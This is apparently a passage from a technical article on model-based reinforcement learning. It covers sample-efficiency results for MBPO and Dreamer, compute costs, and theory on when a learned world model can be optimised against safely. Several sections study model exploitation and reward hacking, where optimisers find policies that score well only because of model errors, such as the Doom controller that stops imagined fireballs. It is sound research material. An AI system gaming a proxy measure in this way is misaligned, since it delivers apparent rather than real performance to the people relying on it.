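On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time movement on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 40 minutes on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. It also learned tasks that were difficult for PETS, such as Ant.

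Janner and colleagues tested whether more frequent replay could explain the gain, as it had on Atari. They ran SAC on Hopper without the model but with as many policy updates per real step as MBPO, and it learned only marginally faster than ordinary SAC. Yet MBPO kept much of its advantage with one-step rollouts, where it seems it should have had none if the replay explanation were right. This is probably because MBPO uses the model to predict what would happen if the current policy acted in an old state, which the buffer does not record, rather than reusing the stored actions.

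Longer rollouts helped only up to a point. The Hopper model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them were worse than those trained on short rollouts. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

### The same method on other tasks

MBPO's results came from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, reproduced MBPO's advantage over SAC on six Gym tasks. They then tried 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine and includes many similar robots. There, MBPO at best matched SAC, and on six tasks it never improved on its initial random policy, although SAC, which uses no model, learned at once. A second Dyna-style method, Aligned Latent Models, also failed on six tasks where the same method without imagined data did well.

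Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested several explanations:

- **Inaccurate models.** Prediction error settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks, but stayed above 25% on the failing Control Suite tasks and above 100% on the two hopper tasks. Even a small share of imagined data badly damaged learning on humanoid-stand, in which a simulated humanoid has to get up and stay upright.
- **Poor settings.** They tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two of the failing tasks, and none worked consistently.
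- **Bad value estimates.** MBPO's value estimates were often far too low. Limiting their size helped only partly.
- **Networks that stop learning.** Resetting the policy and value networks periodically rescued MBPO on some tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better still on most.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every imagined step was exact. MBPO could then learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Model error was therefore only part of the problem. They concluded at the time that the gap was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it.

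Less than a year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) closed much of the gap themselves. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, they traced the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its networks.

MBPO uses the same network to predict the next state and the reward, which can have very different scales. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the state includes a joint speed with a variance of 100, and the reward has a variance of 0.01. With a plain squared-error loss, a network that always predicted the average reward would add only 0.01 to its loss, so training would do little to correct it. On humanoid-stand, MBPO's predicted rewards clustered near zero although the recorded rewards were much higher. Since the model generated 95% of each training batch, these false rewards far outnumbered the real ones, and the value estimates collapsed.

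MBPO also predicts the change in the state instead of the next state. This usually works well when things move slowly, because the state changes little between steps, but on humanoid-stand it made the networks' predictions much more uncertain.

The fix was to rescale the reward and state targets separately and predict the next state directly. Neither change worked well alone. Together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven Control Suite tasks where it had previously failed (one more than the earlier count), without losing performance on Gym. So the savings had disappeared on those five tasks largely because of a flaw in one design, which didn't show up on Gym. The test with the exact simulator is harder to explain this way, since better training targets can't improve a model that is already perfect.

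### Dreamer and the current comparisons

DreamerV3 was the obvious exception to the failures on the Control Suite. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained it on more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. Like its predecessors, DreamerV3 trains the policy on rollouts in a compressed internal state; its rollouts are 16 steps long. It set new records on the Control Suite with budgets of 500,000 steps for tasks with direct sensor readings and a million for tasks with camera images.

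DreamerV3 is also designed to handle numbers of very different sizes. It predicts a compressed version of each sensor reading x, sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into about 6.9 and leaves small numbers almost unchanged. It predicts rewards as probabilities over a set of bins, so a large reward doesn't produce a larger training signal than a small one. These choices may partly explain why it succeeded where MBPO failed.

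DreamerV3's savings depend on which method it is compared with. On DMLab, a set of tasks in 3D mazes, it did better after 100 million frames than two earlier model-free systems did after a billion, though Hafner and colleagues note that those systems were not designed to save data. On the 26 Atari games used to test SimPLe, with the same limit of two hours of play per game, DreamerV3 beat both SimPLe and the model-free method SPR. EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model, scored higher still, but it also restarted games early to collect more varied data.

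Model-free methods have improved as well. In a 2025 comparison that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite, a model-free method called MR.Q was the strongest overall across continuous control benchmarks. The model-based DreamerV3 beat it on Atari, but with a model 40 times larger. So neither model-based nor model-free methods need fewer real steps in general, and a comparison on one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

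A striking recent example of these savings comes from Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires a long sequence of steps, such as gathering wood, making tools and mining iron. DreamerV3 was the first system to find diamonds without human data or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found one within 100 million steps. At the game's 20 steps per second, that is about 1,400 hours of play, whereas an experienced human needs about 20 minutes.

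Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without practising in the game itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. During testing, a fixed sequence of prompts specified which item the agent should work towards next. The agent found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%.

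The claim of "100 times less data" is relative to VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. Without practice in the game, VPT rarely got further than making sticks. The world model accounts for only part of the improvement over VPT, because plain imitation of the 2,541 hours, with a modern network and no world model, already did better. One difference is that the recordings contain the players' true actions, while VPT learned from a program's guesses about which keys the YouTube players had pressed.

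Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after it is optimised inside the world model is a fairer test of that optimisation, because the data and the world model are the same. This training raised the success rate and shortened the time to each milestone, and the hardest items improved most. An imitation agent that started from Gemma 3, a large vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of episodes.

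World models could also reduce the amount of labelled data needed. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's image predictions recovered at least 85% of the accuracy gained from having actions for all of them. The researchers did not test whether an agent trained in that model would still find diamonds.

### The cost in computation

Fewer real steps usually mean more computation.

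| Method and task | Real experience | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna, maze | 62,000 steps; Q-learning took 531,000 | About six times that of Q-learning |
| SimPLe, each Atari game | 102,400 steps; retuned Rainbow did about as well with 100,000 | 15.2 million imagined steps; Rainbow replayed 3.2 million stored ones |
| MBPO, Ant | 300,000 steps; SAC took 3 million | 400 imagined rollouts and 20 to 40 policy updates per real step |
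| DreamerV3, Minecraft | Up to 100 million steps | One GPU for nine days |
| Dreamer 4, Minecraft | 2,541 recorded hours and no play of its own | Training on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips |

The Atari row understates the difference, because generating a step with a neural network takes much longer than reading one from memory.

MBPO uses extra computing to save real steps, and a rough calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite a figure of about 0.6 seconds per real step for its original program on Gym tasks. At that rate, 300,000 steps on Ant take 50 hours of computing and save 2.7 million real steps, or about 0.07 seconds of computing per step saved. That isn't worthwhile if the environment is a simulator that runs thousands of steps per second. A robot arm that takes ten actions a second needs 0.1 seconds per step, which is longer than the computing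 takes, even before counting wear, resets and supervision. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's own program, which uses only one-step rollouts, runs about 40 times faster and needs less than 0.002 seconds of computing per step saved.

Long computing times also make results harder to check. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that running their comparison on six tasks, with six runs of each, would have taken 104 days on one GPU with the original program. This may help explain why so few people had tested MBPO on the Control Suite in the five years after MBPO appeared.

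DreamerV3 users can reduce the number of real steps needed by using more computation. Hafner and colleagues trained models with 12 million to 400 million parameters, and the larger ones scored higher and needed fewer real steps. More training updates per real step reduced the number of steps further.

### When the savings disappear

A learned model saves the most real trials within a limited range of data budgets. Kaiser and colleagues ran SimPLe with budgets from 20,000 to a million real steps. Results were poor at 20,000 steps but nearly as good at 50,000 as at 100,000. They kept improving until 500,000, by which point PPO without a model did equally well, even though PPO is the less data-efficient of the usual baselines. This fits the bias-variance trade-off, in which a biased model gives better results only while real data are scarce. Kaiser and colleagues also suggest that training in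 the model had left the policy with very little randomness by 100,000 steps, so it explored too little to benefit from further real practice.

Savings can also disappear when the model's form doesn't suit the environment. Even the repaired MBPO failed on both hopper tasks in the Control Suite. The hopper has a contact sensor whose reading jumps when its foot touches the ground, but MBPO's networks each predict a single bell curve. If a sensor reads either 0 or 10, such a network may predict 5, which never occurs. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor, MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but still failed on hopper-hop.

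Discarding doubtful predictions does not necessarily help. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested M2AC and MACURA, two methods based on MBPO that filter or penalise imagined steps when the model is uncertain. Both performed about as well as a random policy on humanoid-stand until they received the same fix as MBPO.

Finally, published step counts normally leave out the trials used to find good settings. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's search for working settings took 441 runs and about 46 million steps in total, more than 15 times as many steps as SAC needed to learn Ant. In a simulator, such a search uses only computing time. A team with one robot has to test each setting in real trials, so a long search can use up all the trials the method would otherwise save.

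## Why does the optimiser find and exploit the model's errors?

A candidate's score in a learned model is its true value plus the model's error. A search for high scores therefore favours candidates with large positive errors as well as good candidates, even though nobody designed it to. Researchers call it *model exploitation* when the optimiser settles on behaviour that scores well because of the model's errors but does worse in reality.

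Four mechanisms help the optimiser find and exploit the model's errors. First, picking the candidate with the highest score favours candidates that the model overrates. Second, the new policy moves away from the data the model was trained on. Third, prediction errors grow over a rollout. Fourth, a program can copy value estimates from imagined states that never occur. Searching with gradients can also make the errors easier to find.

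### The optimiser's curse

Suppose ten policies for the robot arm are equally good, and the model's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 too high. With 100 policies it will be about 2.5 too high, and with 1,000 about 3.2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

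The effect does not depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let A be the policy with the highest score and B the policy with the highest true value. Then

score(A) − true(A) ≥ score(A) − true(B) ≥ score(B) − true(B)

The first step holds because B's true value is at least as high as A's, and the second because A's score is at least as high as B's. If scores are right on average for each policy, the last expression averages zero, so on average A's score is at least as high as its true value. More imagined rollouts don't fix this, because the score includes the model's error.

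The curse is weaker when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. With three candidates whose true values are 1 apart, the best candidate gets the highest score 73% of the time, and the highest score is too high by 0.54 on average. (The original article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler traced to a faulty simulation in their 2007 correction.) With true values 2 apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.21.

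Selection also inflates the winner's score less when the policies share errors, because shared errors cancel in the comparison. If the errors of 100 equally good policies have a correlation of 0.75, selection adds about 1.25 to the winner's score, instead of the 2.5 it would add if the errors were independent.

Candidates usually differ in quality, so selecting the highest scores favours better candidates as well as ones the model overrates. Suppose the true values and the model's errors are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, half of it from real differences, so a candidate's true value is on average half its score.

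| Candidates | Overestimate if all are equally good | Predicted value of the winner if they differ | Value it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The best-scored of 100 policies delivers only half of what the model predicted, but the team is still better off than if it had picked a policy at random, which would deliver 0. Even if the errors are three times as large, the best-scored policy is worth about 0.8, against a prediction of 7.9.

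Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. In this example that means halving every score, which corrects the prediction but doesn't change which candidate is chosen. The choice can change if the model is more reliable for some candidates than for others. A score of 3 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 2.4, while a score of 4 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.8. Ben-Haim points out that someone has to supply the probabilities for this calculation.

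### When selection does harm

Normally distributed errors do the optimiser unusually little harm because very large ones almost never occur. Suppose instead that the model scores 99% of candidates perfectly and hugely overrates the other 1%, by amounts so varied that true quality hardly affects which of them scores highest. With ten candidates, there is a 90% chance that none is overrated, and the winner is worth 1.4 on average. With 100, the chance falls to 37% and the average to 0.9. With 1,000, the search almost certainly finds an overrated candidate, and the winner is worth no more than a random pick. The real result is best with about 25 candidates. Searching beyond that makes it worse, while the predicted score keeps rising.

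A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are relatively likely. Several papers have studied how heavy tails affect Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that harder selection raises the expected true value without limit if true values have no upper limit and the errors are independent of them and have a thin enough tail, as normal errors do. This guarantee fails when the errors are heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal.

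The weight of the tail matters, but so does the way the error depends on the true value. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), this dependence means that maximising the score minimises the true value, and a thinner tail makes the decline faster. It therefore matters whether a learned model's largest overestimates fall on bad candidates, and there is good reason to expect that they often will.

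### Leaving the data behind

Training does little to constrain a model's predictions outside the recorded data, and nothing keeps an optimiser that maximises predicted return close to that data. If the arm's log contains only gentle movements, the model has to extrapolate when a policy swings the arm at full speed. A full-speed swing is also more likely to go badly on the real arm.

Suppose 90 of 100 policies resemble the data and are each worth 0, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are reckless and each worth −2, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 5 because they are unfamiliar. A policy picked at random would be worth −0.2 on average. One of the ten reckless policies gets the highest score almost nine times out of ten, so picking the policy with the highest score yields about −1.7 on average. Optimising is therefore worse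 than picking at random, even though the errors within each group are normally distributed and average zero.

A similar problem affects the value estimates that planners use for rewards beyond the end of a rollout. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines TD-MPC2, which learns values from one policy's behaviour but chooses real actions with a separate search. The search evaluates actions that the policy would rarely take, where the estimates are unreliable, and picks those whose values are too high. Later updates use these inflated values as targets, so the error can reinforce itself.

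In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found that when TD-MPC2 learned to make a simulated dog run, it overestimated values early in training but underestimated them by the end. They concluded that the mechanisms may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

### Compounding error over a rollout

During an imagined rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose a model misplaces a robot's gripper by 1 mm per step. If old errors neither grow nor shrink and each new one points randomly forwards or backwards along a line, the predicted position is typically off by about 7 mm after 50 steps. But the optimiser chooses the actions, and these affect which errors occur. If it finds a sequence in which every error shifts the predicted position towards the handle the gripper is meant to grasp, the prediction is off by 50 mm, and the plan looks successful although the real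 gripper would miss the handle.

The dynamics can greatly reduce or increase the accumulated error. If each step shrinks existing errors by 10%, the total never exceeds 10 mm. If each step enlarges them by 10%, errors in the same direction add up to 16 mm after ten steps and more than a metre after 50. Long before that, the model would be predicting from arm positions unlike any in its training data, so its error per step would probably have grown too.

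Training a model on its own imperfect predictions can slow the compounding of its errors. But Holland, Talvitie and Bowling found in 2018 that even with training designed to limit this compounding, the model's imperfections eventually overwhelmed any useful signal in the imagined rollouts.

### Values from states that never occur

Short rollouts limit compounding error, but they need an estimate of the value of the state where they stop. If the model predicts an impossible state, the agent can never visit it to learn its true value. Its estimated value then depends on how the values were initialised and how the network generalises from other states.

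Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues call such estimates *hallucinated values* in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020). They propose that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states hinders learning. To test this, they built Borderworld, a 42-by-42 grid in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre. A border of unreachable squares surrounds the area where the agent can move. They gave the agent a model that was perfect except that it predicted the agent could step into the border. They also set all values to 1 at the start.

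If the discount factor is 0.95, a square 30 steps from the goal has a true value of 0.95²⁹, about 0.23. An imagined step into the border has a value of 0.95 × 1, so walking into the wall looks about four times as good as walking to the goal. However often the agent tries this, it never reaches the border square, so it never corrects that square's value.

Aminmansour and colleagues compared versions of Dyna over 250,000 steps and 30 runs. Three versions could update the values of real states towards those of imagined states. These improved slightly and then stopped improving, and their value maps showed high values next to the border. Two versions ran the model backwards from real states and updated values only towards those of real states, and both learned to reach the goal.

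Borderworld was designed to produce the problem, so results with ordinary learned models matter more. On two standard tasks, Catcher and Puddleworld, the same three versions did worse than Q-learning without a model. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, two of the three beat Q-learning. The version that ran the model backwards for several steps did best overall. A version that took only one backward step did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, so avoiding hallucinated values was not enough to match Q-learning there. The multi-step version also spreads information about rewards faster, so its better results may be partly due to that rather than to avoiding hallucinated values.

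Retraining the model on new experience every 32 steps helped some versions and hurt others. Aminmansour and colleagues note one reason new data may not correct every error. If an imagined state has too low a value, the agent avoids the actions that seem to lead there, so it never collects the data that would show the mistake.

The optimiser's curse also affects these updates, and an error that barely matters in one choice can grow when a program repeats the choice in every update. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state. With four equally good actions and independent errors of standard deviation 1, that maximum is too high by about 1 on average. In the extreme case where this happened in every state and the errors never shrank, the overestimates would compound until values were about 20 too high at a discount factor of 0.95.

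### Gradients and adversarial inputs

Image classifiers are vulnerable to *adversarial* inputs. Someone can follow the classifier's gradient to change an image until it is classified as a cat with high confidence, although a person would see no cat. Planning by gradient through a world model is a similar calculation, but it changes a sequence of actions instead of an image.

Suppose a plan consists of 100 numbers, and near the current plan the model's error changes by 0.1 for each unit of change in any of them. Shifting every number by 0.1, up or down at random, typically changes the error by 0.1. If each number instead shifts by 0.1 in the direction that raises the predicted score, the error changes by 1, ten times as much. The gradient gives all 100 directions at once, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of numbers in the plan.

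*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on a maze task using DINO-WM, a world model that predicts compressed image features. It compared the distance to the goal that the model predicted for a plan with the distance that the same plan achieved in the simulator. Gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance but did not reduce the true one. With the cross-entropy method, which samples plans and keeps the best, the two distances were almost the same. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradient steps reach unfamiliar states more easily, and that training a model to predict the next state does nothing to make its gradients smooth.

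However, sampling action sequences does not reliably stop a planner from exploiting the model's errors. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the cross-entropy method on DINO-WM for a task called Wall, in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences per round, and the researchers executed its current plan in the simulator after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

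Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this loss ranged from 0% to 68%. It was 0% for the cross-entropy method on DINO-WM's maze task. This agrees with Agrawal and colleagues' result and suggests that the apparent safety of sampling depends on the task. Part of the trouble on Wall came from training data in which some recorded positions did not match the images.

The failing plans were hard to recognise from the model's predictions. On Wall, all but one of them had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image was. Limiting actions to the range in the data reduced the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the loss stayed at 16% on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. On Cube, the planner had mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

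### The Doom experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the best-known example of model exploitation. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely in games simulated by the second network, using an evolutionary method that keeps and varies the controllers that survive longest.

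In some games during early runs, the controller moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. In others, a fireball started to form and the agent's movements made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the predictive network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. This made it easier to find movements that pushed the network into states where no fireballs appeared.

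Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's errors harder to exploit by changing its *temperature*, which controls how random its predictions are. The model assigns probabilities to several possible futures, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't. At a low temperature it nearly always generates the most likely future, and raising the temperature makes unlikely ones appear more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

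| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller got a nearly perfect score without having to find a trick and learned nothing about dodging. A random policy scores 210 in the real game, with a standard deviation of 108, so scores of 193 and 196 are about what an untrained player would get.

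Choosing the temperature by the score in the model would have selected the worst of the five controllers in the real game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, with fireballs that moved less predictably and occasional deaths for no visible reason. Under those conditions, a trick that needs a precise response from the network probably fails too often to be worth learning, while dodging still works. At 1.30 there was too much randomness, and the real score fell again. Finding the best temperature required playing the real game at each setting.

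### When exploitation is small

Optimising against a model can leave only a small gap between predicted and actual returns. At each time step, Spieler and Behnke's method, Dream-MPC, takes five action sequences from a trained policy, improves each with one gradient step through the model, and carries out the first action of the best one. They tested a version built on Dreamer on Acrobot Swingup, where a two-link pendulum must swing upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, predicted and actual returns differed little. This version did not penalise uncertain predictions, so such a penalty can't explain the result.

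Spieler and Behnke suggest that the 15-step planning horizon in this version was short enough to keep errors small, and that replanning may have corrected some of the rest. After each action, the planner starts again from the actual outcome, so errors from the previous rollout do not carry over. The later actions of each plan, where compounding errors make predictions least reliable, are never carried out as planned. They count for only a tenth of the starting point for the next plan, and the trained policy supplies the rest.

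The small amount of search probably also helped. Dream-MPC needed 75 model evaluations per action in this test, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an earlier planner that uses the cross-entropy method. Dream-MPC considers only five candidates and makes one small improvement to each, so the plan stays close to what the policy would have done and the search has little chance of finding a rare large error in the model.

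This evidence is limited to one task, where the agent scored only about 147 out of 1,000, so the model was accurately predicting a poor performance. In other tests of Dream-MPC, extending the horizon or adding optimisation steps worsened results in some environments, which Spieler and Behnke tentatively attribute to model error. On the running-dog task, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns. This relationship was weaker with planning than with the policy alone, which fits Spieler and Behnke's view that replanning reduces the damage from errors without removing it.

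Tian and colleagues' results on Cube support that view. With replanning, the cross-entropy method succeeded 70% of the time, rising to 81% when they penalised plans whose actions did not match the movements the model predicted. Exploitation therefore probably caused some of the remaining failures under replanning.

Replanning works only if the next plan can undo the damage. In Borderworld, an agent that replans next to the wall finds the same false value there and walks into the wall again. Replanning also fails at the edge of a cliff, where one wrong action can cause a fall that no later plan can reverse.

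## Can a model be accurate enough to optimise against safely?

In principle, a model can be accurate enough to optimise against safely if its predictions are nearly right in every situation and the task is short enough. But the accuracy required rises steeply with the length of the task, and even the model's worst prediction must meet it. The error in that prediction is very hard to measure. Over long tasks, a model that is accurate by ordinary standards can still rank some policies in the wrong order.

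### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's return in a model can be from its real return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly. Let δ be the model's worst-case error, the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. If the real arm never drops the cup and the model gives a 1% chance of a drop, the error there is 0.01. With h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the textbook form of the lemma is

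|J(π, p) − J(π, p̂)| ≤ h(h − 1)δ

for every policy π. The limit grows with roughly the square of the horizon because the model can go wrong on any of about h steps, and each mistake can make all the remaining reward wrong, which is worth up to h.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that this counts some errors repeatedly. Once the arm has dropped the cup in the model, it can't drop it again. Their corrected limit is

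h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

They also showed that no smaller limit is possible. Suppose the arm earns 1 per step for holding the cup. In reality it never drops the cup, but in the model it has a 1% chance per step of dropping it permanently. With h = 20, the true return is 20 and the model's is about 16.8. This gap of about 3.2 is the largest the formula allows.

| Horizon h (also the largest possible return) | Worst-case error δ | Textbook limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
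|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 50 |

A policy optimised in the model can fall short of the policy that is best in the real environment by up to twice the limit. The best policy's score in the model may be too low by the full limit, and the chosen policy's score may be too high by the same amount. At h = 20 and δ = 0.01, the lemma guarantees only that the chosen policy is within 6.4 of the best, out of a possible 20.

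Kearns and Singh proved the original simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), for a program that explores an unknown environment. They used it to define a "known" state as one where the program has tried every action often enough to rely on the model's predictions. The number of tries grows with the fourth power of (states × steps × largest return / allowed error). With 100 states, 20 steps, returns of up to 20 and an allowed error of 1, that is over 10¹⁸ tries, ignoring constants. They wanted to prove that the number was polynomial, not to set a practical target.

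The lemma is also a poor fit for a real arm, whose position is continuous. If a model always misplaces the gripper by a millimetre, its predicted state never exactly matches the real one, so δ is 1 although the prediction is nearly perfect. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version for deterministic systems that uses distances instead:

|J(π, p) − J(π, p̂)| ≤ h·e_r + γh·c·e_s / (1 − γK)

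Here e_r and e_s are the model's largest one-step errors in the reward and the state. The constant c is the most the reward can change per unit of difference in state, and K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference between two states. Both include the effect of the policy reacting to that difference. With γ = 0.95, the formula multiplies c·e_s by about 130 if each step shrinks differences by 10% (K = 0.9), and by 380 if they stay the same size (K = 1). If each step can enlarge them by 10% (K = 1.1), γK is above 1 and the formula gives no guarantee.

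### Planning over a shorter horizon

A team with little data can reduce the damage by planning less far ahead than the task requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied a planner that uses a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the real return. If h is the true horizon, k is the planning horizon and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the best policy is, with high probability, at most

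(h − k) + 2k²s

where s is a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and the second is the cost of relying on the model. With h = 100 and s = 0.01, the limit is lowest at k = 25. Four times as much data halves s and moves the best k to 50. The limit itself is still 87.5 out of 100 in the first case, so it is more useful for showing the direction of the trade-off than for predicting the loss.

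Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. With a discount factor of 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, whatever the dynamics. As the discount factor approaches 1, almost any policy is optimal for some dynamics, so the planner has many more policies to choose from and more chances to pick one that fits the errors in its data.

They tested this on 1,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The models came from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, and rose with the amount of data. Choosing it by cross-validation, which tests each policy in a model fitted to held-out data, came close to the best fixed value at every data size. But a model fitted to a small held-out set also has errors,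 which can favour short-sighted policies.

### Reversed rankings

A wrong score does no harm if the model still puts the policies in the right order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by ranking. The real dynamics p and the model p̂ are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

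J(π, p) > J(π′, p) and J(π′, p̂) > J(π, p̂)

π is better than π′ in reality but worse in the model. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, even if no optimiser ever finds it.

Their main theorem is that two sets of dynamics are exploitable if neither is *trivial*, they are not *equivalent*, and the policy set contains an *open subset*. Dynamics are trivial if every policy in the set gets the same return, and two sets of dynamics are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The policy set contains an open subset if it includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes to the action probabilities.

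The proof compares gradients. Suppose that at some policy, small increases in grip force raise the real return by 1 per unit, while changes in speed have no effect. In the model, force has the same effect, but speed also adds 0.1 per unit. Lowering the force by 0.05 units and raising the speed by 1 unit then changes the real return by −0.05 and the model's by +0.05. The old and new policies are therefore a reversed pair, even though the two gradients are less than six degrees apart.

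Such a direction exists wherever the two gradients don't point exactly the same way. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients agreed in direction throughout the open subset, they would agree everywhere, and the two sets of dynamics would be equivalent.

Limiting the search to good policies does not help, because the theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, however small. It also applies to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. A neural network with far fewer parameters than the environment has states can't represent every small change to a policy, so its policies may not include an open subset. But the gradient argument also works for the network's parameters, so a reversed pair exists wherever the two gradients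 with respect to those parameters point in different directions.

A finite list, such as 40 finished policies for the cup, contains no open subset, so the model may rank it correctly. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that any finite list, apart from some degenerate cases, allows an imperfect substitute that never reverses a ranking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that this guarantee does not carry over to dynamics. In their counterexample, one policy earns 1 on every step whatever the dynamics, another always earns 0, and a third earns something in between. Every model ranks these three correctly, so all models are equivalent, and no safe model differs from the others in its rankings. Finite lists can still be safe without the guarantee, but there is not yet a general rule for telling which ones are, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave finding one as an open problem.

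They also show that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as *reward hacking*, in which two reward functions rank two policies in opposite orders under the same dynamics. Given a reversed pair, they construct a new reward that assigns positive values to the states and actions that π′ visits more often than π in the real environment, and negative values to those it visits less often. The new reward ranks π′ above π, while the true reward ranks π above π′. However, not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation. Suppose one reward function gives a positive reward for pressing a left button and another gives it for pressing a right button, whatever the state. They rank a policy that always presses left and one that always presses right in opposite orders, but no error in the dynamics could produce that reversal, because the returns don't depend on the dynamics.

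### The safe horizon

Many reversed pairs involve differences too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also ask when a model can be wrong by more than a tolerance ε, meaning that π is better by more than ε in reality and π′ is better by more than ε in the model. If the two differences together exceed 2ε, the model must misjudge at least one of the policies by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's limit rules this out as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

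H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

This is the *safe horizon*. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 1, which is the most the arm can earn in one step, it simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 allows 11 steps and an error of 0.001 allows about 33, so reducing the error to a tenth only about triples the number of safe steps.

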